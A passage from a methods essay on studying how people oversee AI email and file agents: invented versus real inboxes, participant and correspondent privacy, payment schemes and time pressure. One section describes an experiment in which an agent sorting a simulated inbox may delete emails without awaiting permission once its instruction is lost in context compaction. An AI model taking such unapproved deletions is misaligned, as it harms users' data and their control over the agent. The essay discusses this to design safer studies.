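Pochampally and colleagues argue that the students' objections to the unreviewed email are a lower limit, which is plausible for a first reaction. A student using her own account would also have to worry about what her professor might read. Assigning the task may have inflated the objections, but probably not enough to explain why every student made the same one.

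The study's rating scale would make the claim hard to test. The students' average preference for approval was already close to the maximum, so using real email could raise it only slightly. A better measure might be how much time students would give up to see a preview.

The argument is weaker for behaviour after weeks of use. If the agent sent forty acceptable emails, some students would probably stop wanting previews. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues made a similar change, checking a system's work at first and then handing tasks over once it seemed to be doing well. Other students might stop using the agent for email, which would also end their complaints. Objections among the remaining users could then fall below the laboratory level, although one embarrassing email could revive them. Pochampally and colleagues leave open whether the regret fades with experience.

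A lower bound on how often users object also doesn't imply a lower bound on how often they detect errors. A student may insist on seeing every email and still miss a wrong date in one. With her own files, she might catch fewer mistakes because errors are rarer and other work competes for her attention, or more because she knows the files and has something to lose. A detection rate measured with invented documents could therefore be too low or too high.

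### How the difference can change sign

A simple model shows how the answer can depend on how long people have used an agent. All of its numbers are assumptions, chosen only for illustration:

- In a single session with invented emails, participants read 60% of the drafts before approving them.
- In the first week with their own email, higher stakes multiply this rate by 1.4, to 84%.
- Habituation then reduces the rate by a tenth each week.
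- Anyone who reads a wrong draft has an 80% chance of catching the error, in either setting.

In the laboratory, people catch 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of wrong emails. In week *w* at home, they catch 0.84 × 0.9^(*w* − 1) × 0.80 of them.

| Setting | Drafts read | Wrong emails caught | Difference from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 60% | 48% | – |
| Home, week 1 | 84% | 67% | +19 points |
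| Home, week 4 | 61% | 49% | +1 point |
| Home, week 5 | 55% | 44% | −4 points |
| Home, week 8 | 40% | 32% | −16 points |
| Home, week 12 | 26% | 21% | −27 points |

The same laboratory result underestimates how many errors people catch at home in the first four weeks and overestimates it from the fifth week on. If *k* is the multiplier for stakes and *h* is the share of checking that remains from one week to the next, people catch more errors at home in week *w* as long as *k* × *h*^(*w* − 1) is greater than 1. With a weekly decline of 3% instead of 10%, this remains true until week 12. Knowing the files would also delay the reversal. If owners caught 90% of the errors in drafts they read and strangers caught 80%, the reversal with the 10% decline would come after week 5 instead of week 4.

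The reversal is inevitable in this model only because the model assumes that checking declines forever. In reality, checking might level off above 60%, which the breast-screening results make plausible, or it might recover after a bad email. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models tired reviewers but doesn't test people, argues that asking for approval more often can make the outcome less safe, so an agent that asked only about risky emails might also slow the decline.

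## Choosing whose files the assistant works on, and protecting the people in them

Researchers who can't predict which way invented documents will shift their results can use fewer invented details. Several compromises exist between a fictional professor and the student's live inbox, and each makes different parts of the situation real. The table lists seven set-ups, roughly from least to most real.

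| Set-up | What becomes real | What is lost | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | The participant's opinion | Any work with an agent | Very low | People misjudge what they would do |
| Synthetic files | Work with a functioning agent | Knowledge of the files, privacy, consequences | Low, since one set serves everyone | Participants don't care about errors |
| Synthetic files built around the participant's courses, colleagues and calendar | Familiar names and facts | Consequences, and the history behind the messages | Moderate, with preparation for each person | A wrong detail reminds her that the files are fake |
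| Real files that she selects and redacts | Ownership and knowledge of the files | Sensitive and messy material | Moderate, mostly her time | Only harmless files remain |
| Copy of the real inbox or project, with sending disabled | The whole archive | Replies and effects on other people | High, for secure storage and isolation | Tasks that need the outside world break |
| Live account with delayed sending and undo | Recipients and consequences | Some of the risk and urgency | High, with someone on call | Nobody notices a mistake before the delay ends |
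| Random assignment within ordinary work | Tasks, tools and habits | Control over which errors occur | Very high, over weeks or months | People avoid the condition they dislike |

A study needs to be realistic only in the ways its claim depends on. To find out whether people notice wrong dates in their own calendars, a researcher needs calendars the participants know, but copies will do. To study how people react when an agent embarrasses them, she needs recipients whose opinions matter to the participants.

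### Fitting invented files to the participant

A written scenario has the same weakness as the description of the mouse experiment, because people have to guess how they would act. Synthetic files at least let participants work with an agent. They also make participants easy to compare, because everyone can get the same files with the same errors.

Tailoring the files to each participant makes them somewhat less uniform. Researchers could ask each student for her timetable in advance and have the agent get the day of her chemistry class wrong. She could catch that error from memory, as she might at home, without having to find a second document that contradicts the first.

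*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that used real facts in an invented situation. Participants gave the researchers real personal information, then joined a text-based group discussion in which an agent acted on their behalf. The agent could reveal something true about them, but their friends and colleagues wouldn't see it.

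Users can also practice with tailored files before giving an assistant access to their own. *DoubleAgents* (2025) reports on two PhD students who used an agent to organize academic events. Each first spent at least two hours in simulations with personas based on the real people they might invite. They adjusted the agent's policies and email templates until its proposals matched their expectations, and only then connected it to Gmail.

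The rehearsal protects the eventual recipients, but it also trains the participants and improves the agent. If organizers approve more emails afterward, researchers can't tell whether the cause is practice, better drafts or the move from pretend to real. The personas may also raise privacy problems, because a profile of a real professor contains information about him even if he never said the words in it.

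### Letting participants choose real files

In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 participants downloaded their own records from services such as Amazon, Google and Twitter/X. They ran an agent on these records themselves and sent the researchers only aggregate scores and summary statistics.

In one task, the agent ranked a list that mixed a participant's purchases over three months with 40 other products. Using only earlier Amazon records, it placed at least one real purchase in its top five in 86.6% of 351 tests. Adding Google and YouTube records raised this to 90.0%. The participants' own purchases served as the right answers, so the researchers didn't have to invent a shopper's preferences.

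The experiment measured the agent's predictions rather than how people supervised it, but a study of oversight could process data the same way. Software on the student's computer could count how many drafts she opened, changed and approved, and send back only the counts. But researchers who never see the files can't investigate a strange score or discover that someone ran the software incorrectly.

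Participants can also keep their files private by describing them aloud instead of showing them. For *User Experiences with Suspicious Emails in Virtual Reality Headsets*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2026) asked 40 students to go through only the spam folders of their own Gmail accounts while wearing a headset. The students chose which account to use and which emails to discuss. The researchers recorded the conversation but couldn't see the screen.

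The inboxes were real, but most decisions were hypothetical because students said what they would probably do with each email and were told not to click links or download attachments. Two clicked a link anyway and one opened an attachment, apparently by accident because the headsets were hard to control. Spam is also the part of an inbox people are least likely to care about.

Hiding the screen also left the researchers unable to determine why ten students reported no warning on their emails. Gmail may have failed to show one, or the students may have overlooked it. A study of approval prompts would need to record which prompts appeared, even if it recorded nothing else on the screen.

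### Working on a copy

An agent working on a copy of a real project can make mistakes without damaging the original. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) asked 16 users of coding agents for recordings of their sessions. Three other agents then redid part of each session in a partly reconstructed version of the project. A simulated user built from the recording replied to the agents for up to three turns.

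After reading these replays, 14 of the 16 people changed how they ranked the agents, so they learned something unexpected from seeing agents work on tasks of their own. But the participants only read the replays and didn't supervise the agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not. In 52% of replays in a separate test on 89 recorded sessions, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. Its approvals would be poor evidence of what a person would approve, so a study of oversight should let the owner supervise the copy herself.

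Some work can't be copied. For that separate test, Kim and colleagues used only 65 of the 109 sessions in one public collection. They needed sessions that showed what the user wanted, included an objection to something the agent did, and didn't depend on outside resources such as web pages. A copied inbox has a similar problem because nobody answers the agent's emails. It also goes out of date quickly, so the student may already have written to her professor by the time of the session.

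An agent working on a copy of the student's inbox can still delete a real appointment or file if it can log in to the student's calendar or online storage. Researchers should disconnect these accounts or copy them too.

### Live accounts and ordinary work

The two organizers in the event-planning study used the agent with live email for 4 to 12 days per event. They invited 27 speakers across three events and approved every action the agent took. Requiring approval protected the speakers, but a researcher studying when people choose to approve actions would have to relax that requirement.

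Delayed sending is a weaker protection. The account might hold each email for ten minutes so the student can cancel it, but this helps only if she notices the error. Researchers would catch more errors by reviewing all held emails with her before releasing them. She may also approve drafts more casually if she knows about the delay, so researchers should record her first decision separately from any later cancellation.

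Researchers can study people doing their own work and still compare conditions by assigning tasks to them at random. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then simulated a coin flip for each task to determine whether the developer could use AI.

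Across the 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer on average when they were allowed to use AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with artificial tasks, which found speedups of 21% and 56%. The studies also differed in their tools and participants, so the artificial tasks don't necessarily explain the gap. But Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects contributed to the slowdown, and invented files are usually neither familiar to participants nor part of a large project.

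Such a trial is expensive. At about two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' time alone cost roughly $74,000, and the researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. The trial was also easier to do safely with open-source software than it would be with email. The code was already public, and another developer typically reviewed each change before it became part of the project, whereas nobody checks a student's email before her professor reads it.

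Employers can run larger experiments. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms, in which workers with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. But time saved doesn't show whether workers caught the tool's mistakes. An employee may also find it hard to refuse a study that her manager has approved.

### Deceiving people only about danger

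Researchers who tell participants exactly what will happen lose some realism. In their banking experiment, Schechter and colleagues allowed themselves to deceive participants only by making them believe they were less secure than they really were. For example, the researchers could fake the signs of an attack, but they couldn't promise a secure connection and then expose someone's password.

They enforced the rule with a proxy, a program on the laptop that passed pages between the browser and the bank. Even when the pages looked unsafe, the proxy kept an encrypted connection to the bank and checked that the site was genuine. Unencrypted traffic travelled only between the browser and the proxy, within the laptop. The proxy recorded whether the participant had submitted a password, but not the password itself.

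A study of agents could copy this design. The agent proposes sending an email to the wrong recipient, and the student can approve or refuse. If she approves, the software records her decision and discards the email. She believes the email was sent, so she thinks the risk to her is greater than it is, and the researchers learn her decision without reading the email.

Following the rule doesn't prevent every harm. If the agent appears to send the student's request for an extension but the software has blocked it, she may stop working on the assignment and miss the deadline. Researchers should avoid faking actions that she will rely on, and before she leaves, they should tell her which emails didn't go out. The rule would also forbid telling her that an agent runs only on her computer if it sends her files elsewhere.

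Honest reassurance can also make a study less realistic. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that their consent form, which promised not to record sensitive information, may have made people feel safer than they would at home. This drawback is acceptable, because people can't decide whether to join a study without knowing what it will collect.

Skipping consent altogether makes behaviour more natural but can leave people feeling betrayed. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, who sent students phishing emails without asking them first. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown sender. Many recipients reported feeling angry and violated.

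Sharevski and colleagues obtained consent but didn't mention that they had arranged for each student to be sent a suspicious-looking email the day before. One version contained a genuine Amazon Web Services link and the other a blank Word document, so neither could do harm. The researchers had little control over what happened to the emails. Gmail blocked some and put others in the main inbox without a warning. One student had deleted the email before the session, and another had blocked the sender.

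Debriefing should cover these side effects. For example, the student who blocked the sender might want to unblock it. Schechter and colleagues explained the purpose of their experiment, the fake signs of attack and the precautions they had taken, and showed people how to protect themselves from real attacks. After a study with an agent, participants also need a list of everything it changed, sent or deleted, with the planted errors marked. Some participants may be embarrassed, like the two students who clicked the link. The researchers didn't press them to explain and mentioned that the headset had been oversensitive in their own tests.

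### Correspondents who never agreed

A student who consents to a study of her inbox can't consent for the friend who wrote to her about an illness. The study needs to protect both the people whose old messages the assistant reads and the people who receive new ones from it.

In the United States, a participant's correspondents can also count as research subjects under the Common Rule, the federal rules for research on people. This may happen if researchers obtain, for their study, private information that identifies a living correspondent, even if they never meet that person. An ethics board can waive consent if several conditions are met, including that the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. If the researchers receive only a count of approved emails, they might obtain no information about the correspondents, which is a strong argument for processing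 the messages on the participant's own computer.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, data they have provided to a service. Wang and colleagues cite this right as a basis for using such exports. But exercising it must not harm other people's rights, and the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities doesn't cover a university's research.

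A university that handles a correspondent's messages therefore needs its own legal basis. It must usually inform the correspondent, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, religion or political opinions. Researchers should collect no more personal data than they need and, if the risks are likely to be high, assess them formally in advance. Details vary between countries, so both the ethics board and the university's data-protection officer should see the plan.

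The simplest solution is often to recruit people who write to each other. If all five members of a student project agree to take part, the agent can work on their shared messages and write to any of them. The sample will contain few awkward relationships, such as the one between a student and the professor who grades her. To protect correspondents outside the study, participants could exclude private threads, and the software could block emails to anyone not on an agreed list.

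*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) shows how researchers can ask permission for a small part of people's data at a time. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that detected their conversations with AI systems and any related activity in Gmail afterwards. Each time, it asked whether they would share their browsing from the period between the two. Someone who had agreed before could still refuse, for example after visiting a medical website. This gives participants more control, but each request also reminds them that researchers are interested in what they do.

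### Where the files go

A file's contents can leave a participant's computer even if the file itself stays there. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants used Claude models, which run on remote servers, so any text the agent gave the model left the computer. The researchers addressed this by first converting the raw records into de-identified versions.

Kim and colleagues took similar precautions with recorded coding sessions. Before anything left a participant's computer, they replaced passwords and identifying details, then uploaded only the parts needed for the replays. They also told participants that the companies running the models would receive the sessions. Afterwards, they deleted the uploads and everything they had built from them, including descriptions of how each person wrote and gave instructions, which someone could have used to imitate that person.

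Researchers can delete their own copies but not those held by a model provider. Before recruiting, they should find out how long the provider keeps the data, who can read it and whether it may be used for training. The answers may depend on whether participants use personal accounts or the university's. The GDPR also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on the university's behalf. Running a model on the university's own computers avoids sending files to a provider, but that model may be less capable than the agents people use every day.

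De-identification works less well for email than for a list of purchases. An email about the only student in a seminar who uses a wheelchair identifies her even if it leaves out her name. Removing names can also ruin the study, since nobody can notice that an email is going to the wrong Anna if both Annas have become "[person]". Replacing each name with a different invented one keeps the two Annas distinct, but the owner of the mailbox no longer recognizes her correspondents. The software could restore the real names on her screen after the model has finished.

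### Mistakes that can't be undone

Researchers can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't undo an email the agent has sent to a user's professor. Payments and public posts may also be impossible to reverse. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which actions the agent can take, and build those limits into the software.

Instructing the agent isn't enough protection, because AI systems can drop instructions when they condense a long conversation to save space, the problem *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines. In one of its experiments, an agent sorts a simulated inbox and is supposed to wait for permission before deleting anything. The deletion tool works without permission, so only the instruction protects the emails. Each page of the inbox adds as many as 25 full emails to the conversation, which makes the system more likely to have to condense it, including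 the instruction.

In a study with a real inbox, the deletion tool itself should be unable to run until the participant approves. It should move emails to the trash, as the simulated tool did, and the agent should be unable to empty the trash. The participant also needs a button that stops the agent immediately, and a researcher should test it before every session.

### Who refuses, and what they leave out

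These protections are necessary, but they also affect who takes part and which files they bring. Cautious people are more likely to refuse when the files are real, and those who agree are likely to remove the emails they worry about most. The study is then left with participants who are less cautious and files that are less important.

Suppose that 40 of 100 students are cautious and read 90% of an agent's drafts, while the other 60 read 50%. The average for all 100 is 66%. If half of the cautious students refuse to connect their inboxes and everyone else agrees, the average among participants is 60%, which is 6 points too low. In general, this error equals the covariance between people's probability of taking part and the behaviour being measured, divided by their average probability of taking part. A low participation rate doesn't bias the average if refusal is unrelated to the behaviour.

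Redaction adds a second error. Suppose a fifth of a student's emails are sensitive, and she reads 90% of the agent's drafts for those emails and 50% of its drafts for the others. She reads 58% of the drafts overall, but if she removes the sensitive emails, researchers will measure 50%.

An experiment with invented files can therefore have a more representative sample than one with real files. On average, the students in the OpenClaw experiment said they would hesitate to use the agent with personal accounts, yet all 20 used it with a test account. Some of them might have refused to use their own accounts.

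Some people refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, rather than out of caution. METR's trial had already narrowed from 51 interested developers to about 20 before several dropped out, and Becker and colleagues noted that heavy users of AI may have been less likely to join. This became a serious problem in a follow-up that began in August 2025. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, but a growing number of others declined because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though lower pay probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

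Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks its central estimate is probably a poor guide to AI's real effect on these developers. The true speedup is likely to be larger, in its view, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those that AI was expected to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tests how much this selection could matter by giving different weights to developers and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups, it finds a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall. The 20% figure is not an estimate of the true speedup.

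Random assignment didn't prevent the problem, because developers chose their tasks knowing that a coin flip might forbid AI. Random assignment can still keep a comparison fair among participants if people don't drop out of one group more than the other. In a comparison of real and invented inboxes, researchers should ask everyone to connect a real account before deciding at random who will use it. Otherwise, cautious people will be missing only from the real-inbox group, as may have happened in the banking experiment.

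Researchers can also study the people who refuse to use their real inboxes. They can record how many refuse at each stage and invite them to do a version of the study with invented files. If everyone who agreed to use a real inbox also does this version, researchers can compare the two groups on identical tasks. If the people who refused read many more of the drafts, the results from real inboxes probably understate how carefully people check. Participants who redact their inboxes could report how many emails they removed and broadly why, such as "health" or "money", without revealing what the emails said.

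## Giving the task real consequences and real deadlines

Participants can have something to lose even if they don't use their own inboxes in a study. Researchers can cut participants' pay for a mistake, let the agent edit a document the participants have just spent half an hour writing, or send the agent's emails to someone who will read them. Participants can also bring a task they already have to do, perhaps with a deadline someone else set. The table shows which everyday losses each method can reproduce.

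| Method | Money | Effort | Reputation | Privacy | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the outcome | Yes, in small amounts | No | No | No | No |
| Documents the participant has worked on | No | Yes | No | Only if she writes about herself | No |
| A real recipient who has agreed to take part | No | No | Yes, with one reader | A little | Only if they know each other |
| A task she already has to do | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes |
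| A deadline outside the study | If lateness costs money | Yes | If others are waiting | No | If others are waiting |

A student who loses a $2 bonus because an agent misread her notes has lost little, but she might worry for a week if the same mistake reached her employer. A $20 bonus would give her more reason to check the agent's work, but she still wouldn't have to face anyone afterwards.

### What performance pay changes

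*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which paid online workers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers offered bonuses in 52 of the papers, usually without explaining the amount. They often said they used incentives to make a study more realistic, but only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

Older research found mixed results from paying participants for performance. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 informally chosen experiments that varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped more often when extra effort made a difference, as in clerical work. Another review they discuss, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, found frequent gains in tasks such as spotting typing errors,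 which is similar to checking an agent's drafts. Introducing a small performance bonus was more likely to have an effect than multiplying an existing one.

Performance pay also tended to make results less varied, probably because fewer people responded thoughtlessly. Less variation is usually welcome, but thoughtless responses may be what a study of oversight is meant to measure. If a tenth of users normally approve everything unread, a bonus that makes them start reading hides that habit.

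Extra effort can even make decisions worse. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, participants predicted which students would win honours and had a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula and did slightly worse than those who weren't.

Results from experiments with AI advice also conflict. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often and answered correctly more often when money was at stake. In Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2025), 52 people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI system that was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. One group had a £1.50 bonus at risk and read that the disease was mild, while the other had £4.50 at risk and read that it was life-threatening. The higher-stakes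 group took longer to decide but agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses more often. Trust ratings were similar in both groups.

The larger bonus was also harder to keep. The low-stakes group kept its whole bonus at 75% accuracy and lost it all at 60%, while the high-stakes group needed 90% to keep the whole bonus and lost it all at 75%. Someone who followed the AI on every picture would have scored 70%, enough for two-thirds of the small bonus but none of the large one. High-stakes participants who doubted they could do better than 75% had no financial reason to try. The higher stakes didn't visibly change how important people thought the task was, since both groups gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5.

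Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a penalty more directly. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered alone, saw advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and for some reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one.

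The penalty didn't reliably improve people's use of the advice. It made participants who saw no explanation of the advice about 6% less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. This result is hard to attribute to fear of losing money, because the penalty also raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. People identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time without help, so trying harder may not have helped much.

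### Setting a bonus and a penalty

Before choosing how much to pay, researchers need to decide which behaviour to reward. If they pay a participant for each planted error she catches, she learns that there are errors to find. Paying for each email she finishes encourages her to hurry. It is better to pay her for correct emails and charge her for wrong ones, so that she has to decide whether checking is worth the time.

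Suppose an agent drafts 20 emails, and the participant can approve each one unread or check it first. She earns a bonus *b* for every correct email she sends, including any she has corrected, and loses a penalty *f* for every wrong one. Checking a draft costs her *c* and finds an existing error with probability *d*. If *p* is the chance that a draft is wrong, checking changes her expected pay by

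*p* × *d* × (*b* + *f*) − *c*,

because each error she catches replaces a penalty with a bonus. Checking therefore pays if *p* is greater than *c* / (*d* × (*b* + *f*)).

A participant's time has a cost only if she could use it for something else. Researchers can give her a second task, such as sorting receipts, that pays 20 cents a minute whenever she works on it. If checking a draft takes 30 seconds, the cost of checking, *c*, is 10 cents. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors in drafts she checks, and the researchers want checking to pay only if more than 10% of drafts are wrong. The bonus and penalty must then add up to 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10) = $1.25, for example a bonus of 25 cents and a penalty of $1.

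The researchers can compare this 10% threshold with the number of errors they plan to plant. With errors in 4 of the 20 drafts (20%), each check gains her an average of 10 cents after its cost, so she should check everything. With one error (5%), each check loses her an average of 5 cents, so she should check nothing. With two errors (10%), the choice makes no difference, because she can expect $2.50 if she approves every draft unread, and $4.50 minus the $2 she gives up from the second task if she checks them all.

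People also read at different speeds, so under the same scheme, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile varies from person to person. The table gives these rates, again assuming that people catch 80% of the errors in drafts they check.

| Bonus plus penalty | Checks in 15 seconds | Checks in 30 seconds | Checks in 60 seconds | If 10% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% | Checking pays for no one |
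| $1.25 | 5% | 10% | 20% | It pays for fast readers but not slow ones |
| $5.00 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5% | It pays for everyone |

Suppose the study compares two approval prompts. With a total of 25 cents, participants may ignore both prompts, and with $5 they may read every draft whichever prompt they see. Either way, the study could miss a real difference between the prompts. With an amount in between, the prompt is more likely to affect what participants do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models workers' choices mathematically, likewise finds that a reward for checking most affects workers who are moderately good at checking but otherwise have little reason to do it.

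The split between bonus and penalty matters too. A 5-cent bonus and a $1.20 penalty also add up to $1.25, but with errors in 10% of drafts, participants would do best by refusing every email without reading it. This would show only that they understood the payment scheme, but it would look like extreme caution.

Penalties are harder to arrange than bonuses. Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees strongly object to making participants lose money. Researchers can instead promise a bonus and deduct from it, while protecting the base pay, but once the bonus is gone, further mistakes carry no penalty. Johnson avoided real losses by paying everyone the full £4.50, and explained the deception afterwards. This follows the rule of deceiving people only about danger. However, participants who take part in many studies may not believe the next researcher who threatens a penalty.

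The calculation also assumes that participants know how often the agent is wrong, but they have to guess, and an obvious error in the second email could convince them that errors are common. Researchers should ask participants at the end how many drafts they thought were wrong. Among those who approved every draft, the answers would help distinguish people who expected no errors from people who expected several and didn't care.

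In everyday use, people can also choose which emails to check. Suppose 4 of the 20 drafts go to new recipients, and one of those 4 is wrong, as is one of the other 16. The overall error rate is still 10%, but it is 25% for new recipients and about 6% for the rest. With a threshold of 10%, a participant who notices the pattern should check only the emails to new recipients. Researchers can then see whether participants check the right emails, as well as how many they check.

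In this formula, more frequent errors can make up for smaller stakes. A student might pay $20 to avoid sending a wrong email at home, where 2% of drafts are wrong. In a study where 10% of drafts are wrong, total stakes of only $4 per wrong email would give her the same financial reason to check. But the study wouldn't reproduce the difficulty of staying alert when errors are rare, or her embarrassment when her professor replies.

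### Documents that cost effort to replace

A participant can come to care about an invented file by working on it. She might spend half an hour writing an internship application for a fictional company, then ask an agent to shorten it and tidy the folder. If the agent proposes to overwrite her only full draft, she could lose that work.

A participant has a reason to prevent damage to her application only if she expects to have to repair it. Researchers could require a complete application before the session ends, and keep a hidden backup so that nobody actually has to write one twice.

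Participants who write a document also learn what is in it, so if they catch more errors than strangers do, they may care more, know more, or both. A comparison group could spend the same half hour studying someone else's application and answering questions about it. If the writers still caught more errors, that would be better evidence that having done the work makes people more careful, although writing something may teach more than studying it.

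In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that people behave more realistically when they are immersed in a task and want to do it for its own sake. This makes sense for tasks involving a document someone would hate to lose, but less so for routine approvals.

A study participant can't recreate a year's work on a thesis in half an hour of writing, and she doesn't risk embarrassment or missing out on a job when she applies to a fictional company.

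### Readers who really exist

A participant's reputation is at risk only if the agent's email reaches someone. A professor from another department could agree to answer students' requests for advice. The student would sign the email with her own name, knowing that a careless message would make a poor impression.

Before she agrees to take part, the professor must know that an agent will write some of the emails and may make mistakes. But if the students know that she knows, they can blame the agent for anything embarrassing. One solution is for her to judge every email as the student's own work, without learning which ones an agent wrote. Researchers can truthfully tell the students that she will do this, and explain the errors to her at the end.

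The mistakes should be ones that a second message can correct, such as the wrong date for a meeting. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that separates an agent's actions into those the user can reverse, those another action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. A follow-up message can compensate for a wrong date, but sending a student's medical history to the wrong person is irreversible, and researchers shouldn't risk it.

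A stranger's opinion still matters less to a student than the opinion of a professor who will grade her work or write her a reference. Recruiting pairs who already know each other would be more realistic, but the recipient might forgive a mistake more easily because it happened in a study.

### Tasks people already have to do

People say they check AI output more carefully when they need it for something. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify the information they receive, and 51% said it depends on the situation. One participant said the answer had to be correct for university essays. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. These figures are self-reported, so they give researchers a reason to study tasks people need to do, but they don't measure how carefully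 people do them.

Letting participants choose a task doesn't ensure that they need it done. In a study by Yang and colleagues, 14 participants returned after an experiment with replayed sessions to try a live agent on tasks they had written. These participants may have written tasks to see what the agent could do. To find work that matters, researchers could ask people what they have to finish this week, who is expecting it, and what will happen if it is wrong. People are less likely to choose a task because it would make a good demonstration if researchers ask before mentioning the agent.

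A task that a participant needs to do can put money, reputation and relationships at risk at once, which a bonus cannot do. It also makes participants harder to compare, because one may be cancelling a gym membership while another is applying for a visa. Researchers can give each person two similar tasks and randomly assign a different approval prompt to each task, so that the comparison doesn't depend on differences in stakes between people.

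### A countdown in the laboratory

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI's advice was wrong or only second-best 40% of the time. In one experiment, 316 people each had 20 minutes to solve as many puzzles as possible, but only half saw timers. One timer showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and became negative, but nothing else happened.

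When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people with timers followed the flawed advice 59% of the time, compared with 41% for people without timers. The timers also cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, timers raised the rate of following flawed advice by less, from 36% to 44%.

People in a hurry may accept more wrong advice from an AI and still do better than they would alone. Under time pressure, average scores fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 when people saw the advice at the start, but from 0.66 to 0.51 when they worked without AI. A study that reports only how often people followed bad advice would not show this benefit.

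In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. They found no reliable increase in agreement with flawed advice. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, so the periods without timers were not a fair comparison. Researchers who want to compare hurried and unhurried work should usually assign them to different people.

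Time limits have affected reliance in other tasks too. For some hotel reviews, Haduong and Smith paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Participants hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit. Those who saw explanations written by a language model became worse at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. The change was smaller in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on pathology. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

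A time limit that feels tight in one task may be generous in another, so researchers need to test it first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes three rounds of pilot testing to confirm that people felt rushed with 10 minutes for a task but had enough time with 30.

### A deadline that competes with other work

Study participants facing a countdown can only work faster, check less or run out of time. A student with an assignment due at midnight loses time for it when she checks an agent's email, but she can also skip dinner, neglect another course, ask for an extension or hand in something worse. Laboratory timers can therefore show how people use advice when they hurry, but not whether they would choose to check less if they had those other options.

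The second paid task in the bonus example is a little closer to real conditions, because time spent checking is time taken from other paid work. Researchers could make this competition for participants' time more realistic by sending them messages about the other task while the agent is working, though participants would still forget about both tasks when they left.

To study a real deadline, researchers could recruit students who have an assignment due on Friday and let them use an agent for part of it. They should choose students who are free on both Monday and Thursday and randomly assign each to one of those days, because students who choose to start late may be less careful anyway. If the Thursday group approves more of the agent's actions without reading them, the approaching deadline is a likely reason, although those students may also have made more progress on the assignment.

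Some students will cancel on Thursday because they are too busy, and they are probably the ones under the most pressure. Researchers should report cancellations for each day and try to learn how much work those students had left. They should also make sure the study doesn't cause anyone to miss the deadline. The instructor could agree to give extra time for any delay the study causes, but students who know this in advance will feel less pressure. Ending the Thursday sessions by early evening would protect students without changing the deadline, but researchers would miss the last few hours, when students may be most tempted to approve an email without reading it.

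## Measuring trust and oversight when the files are real

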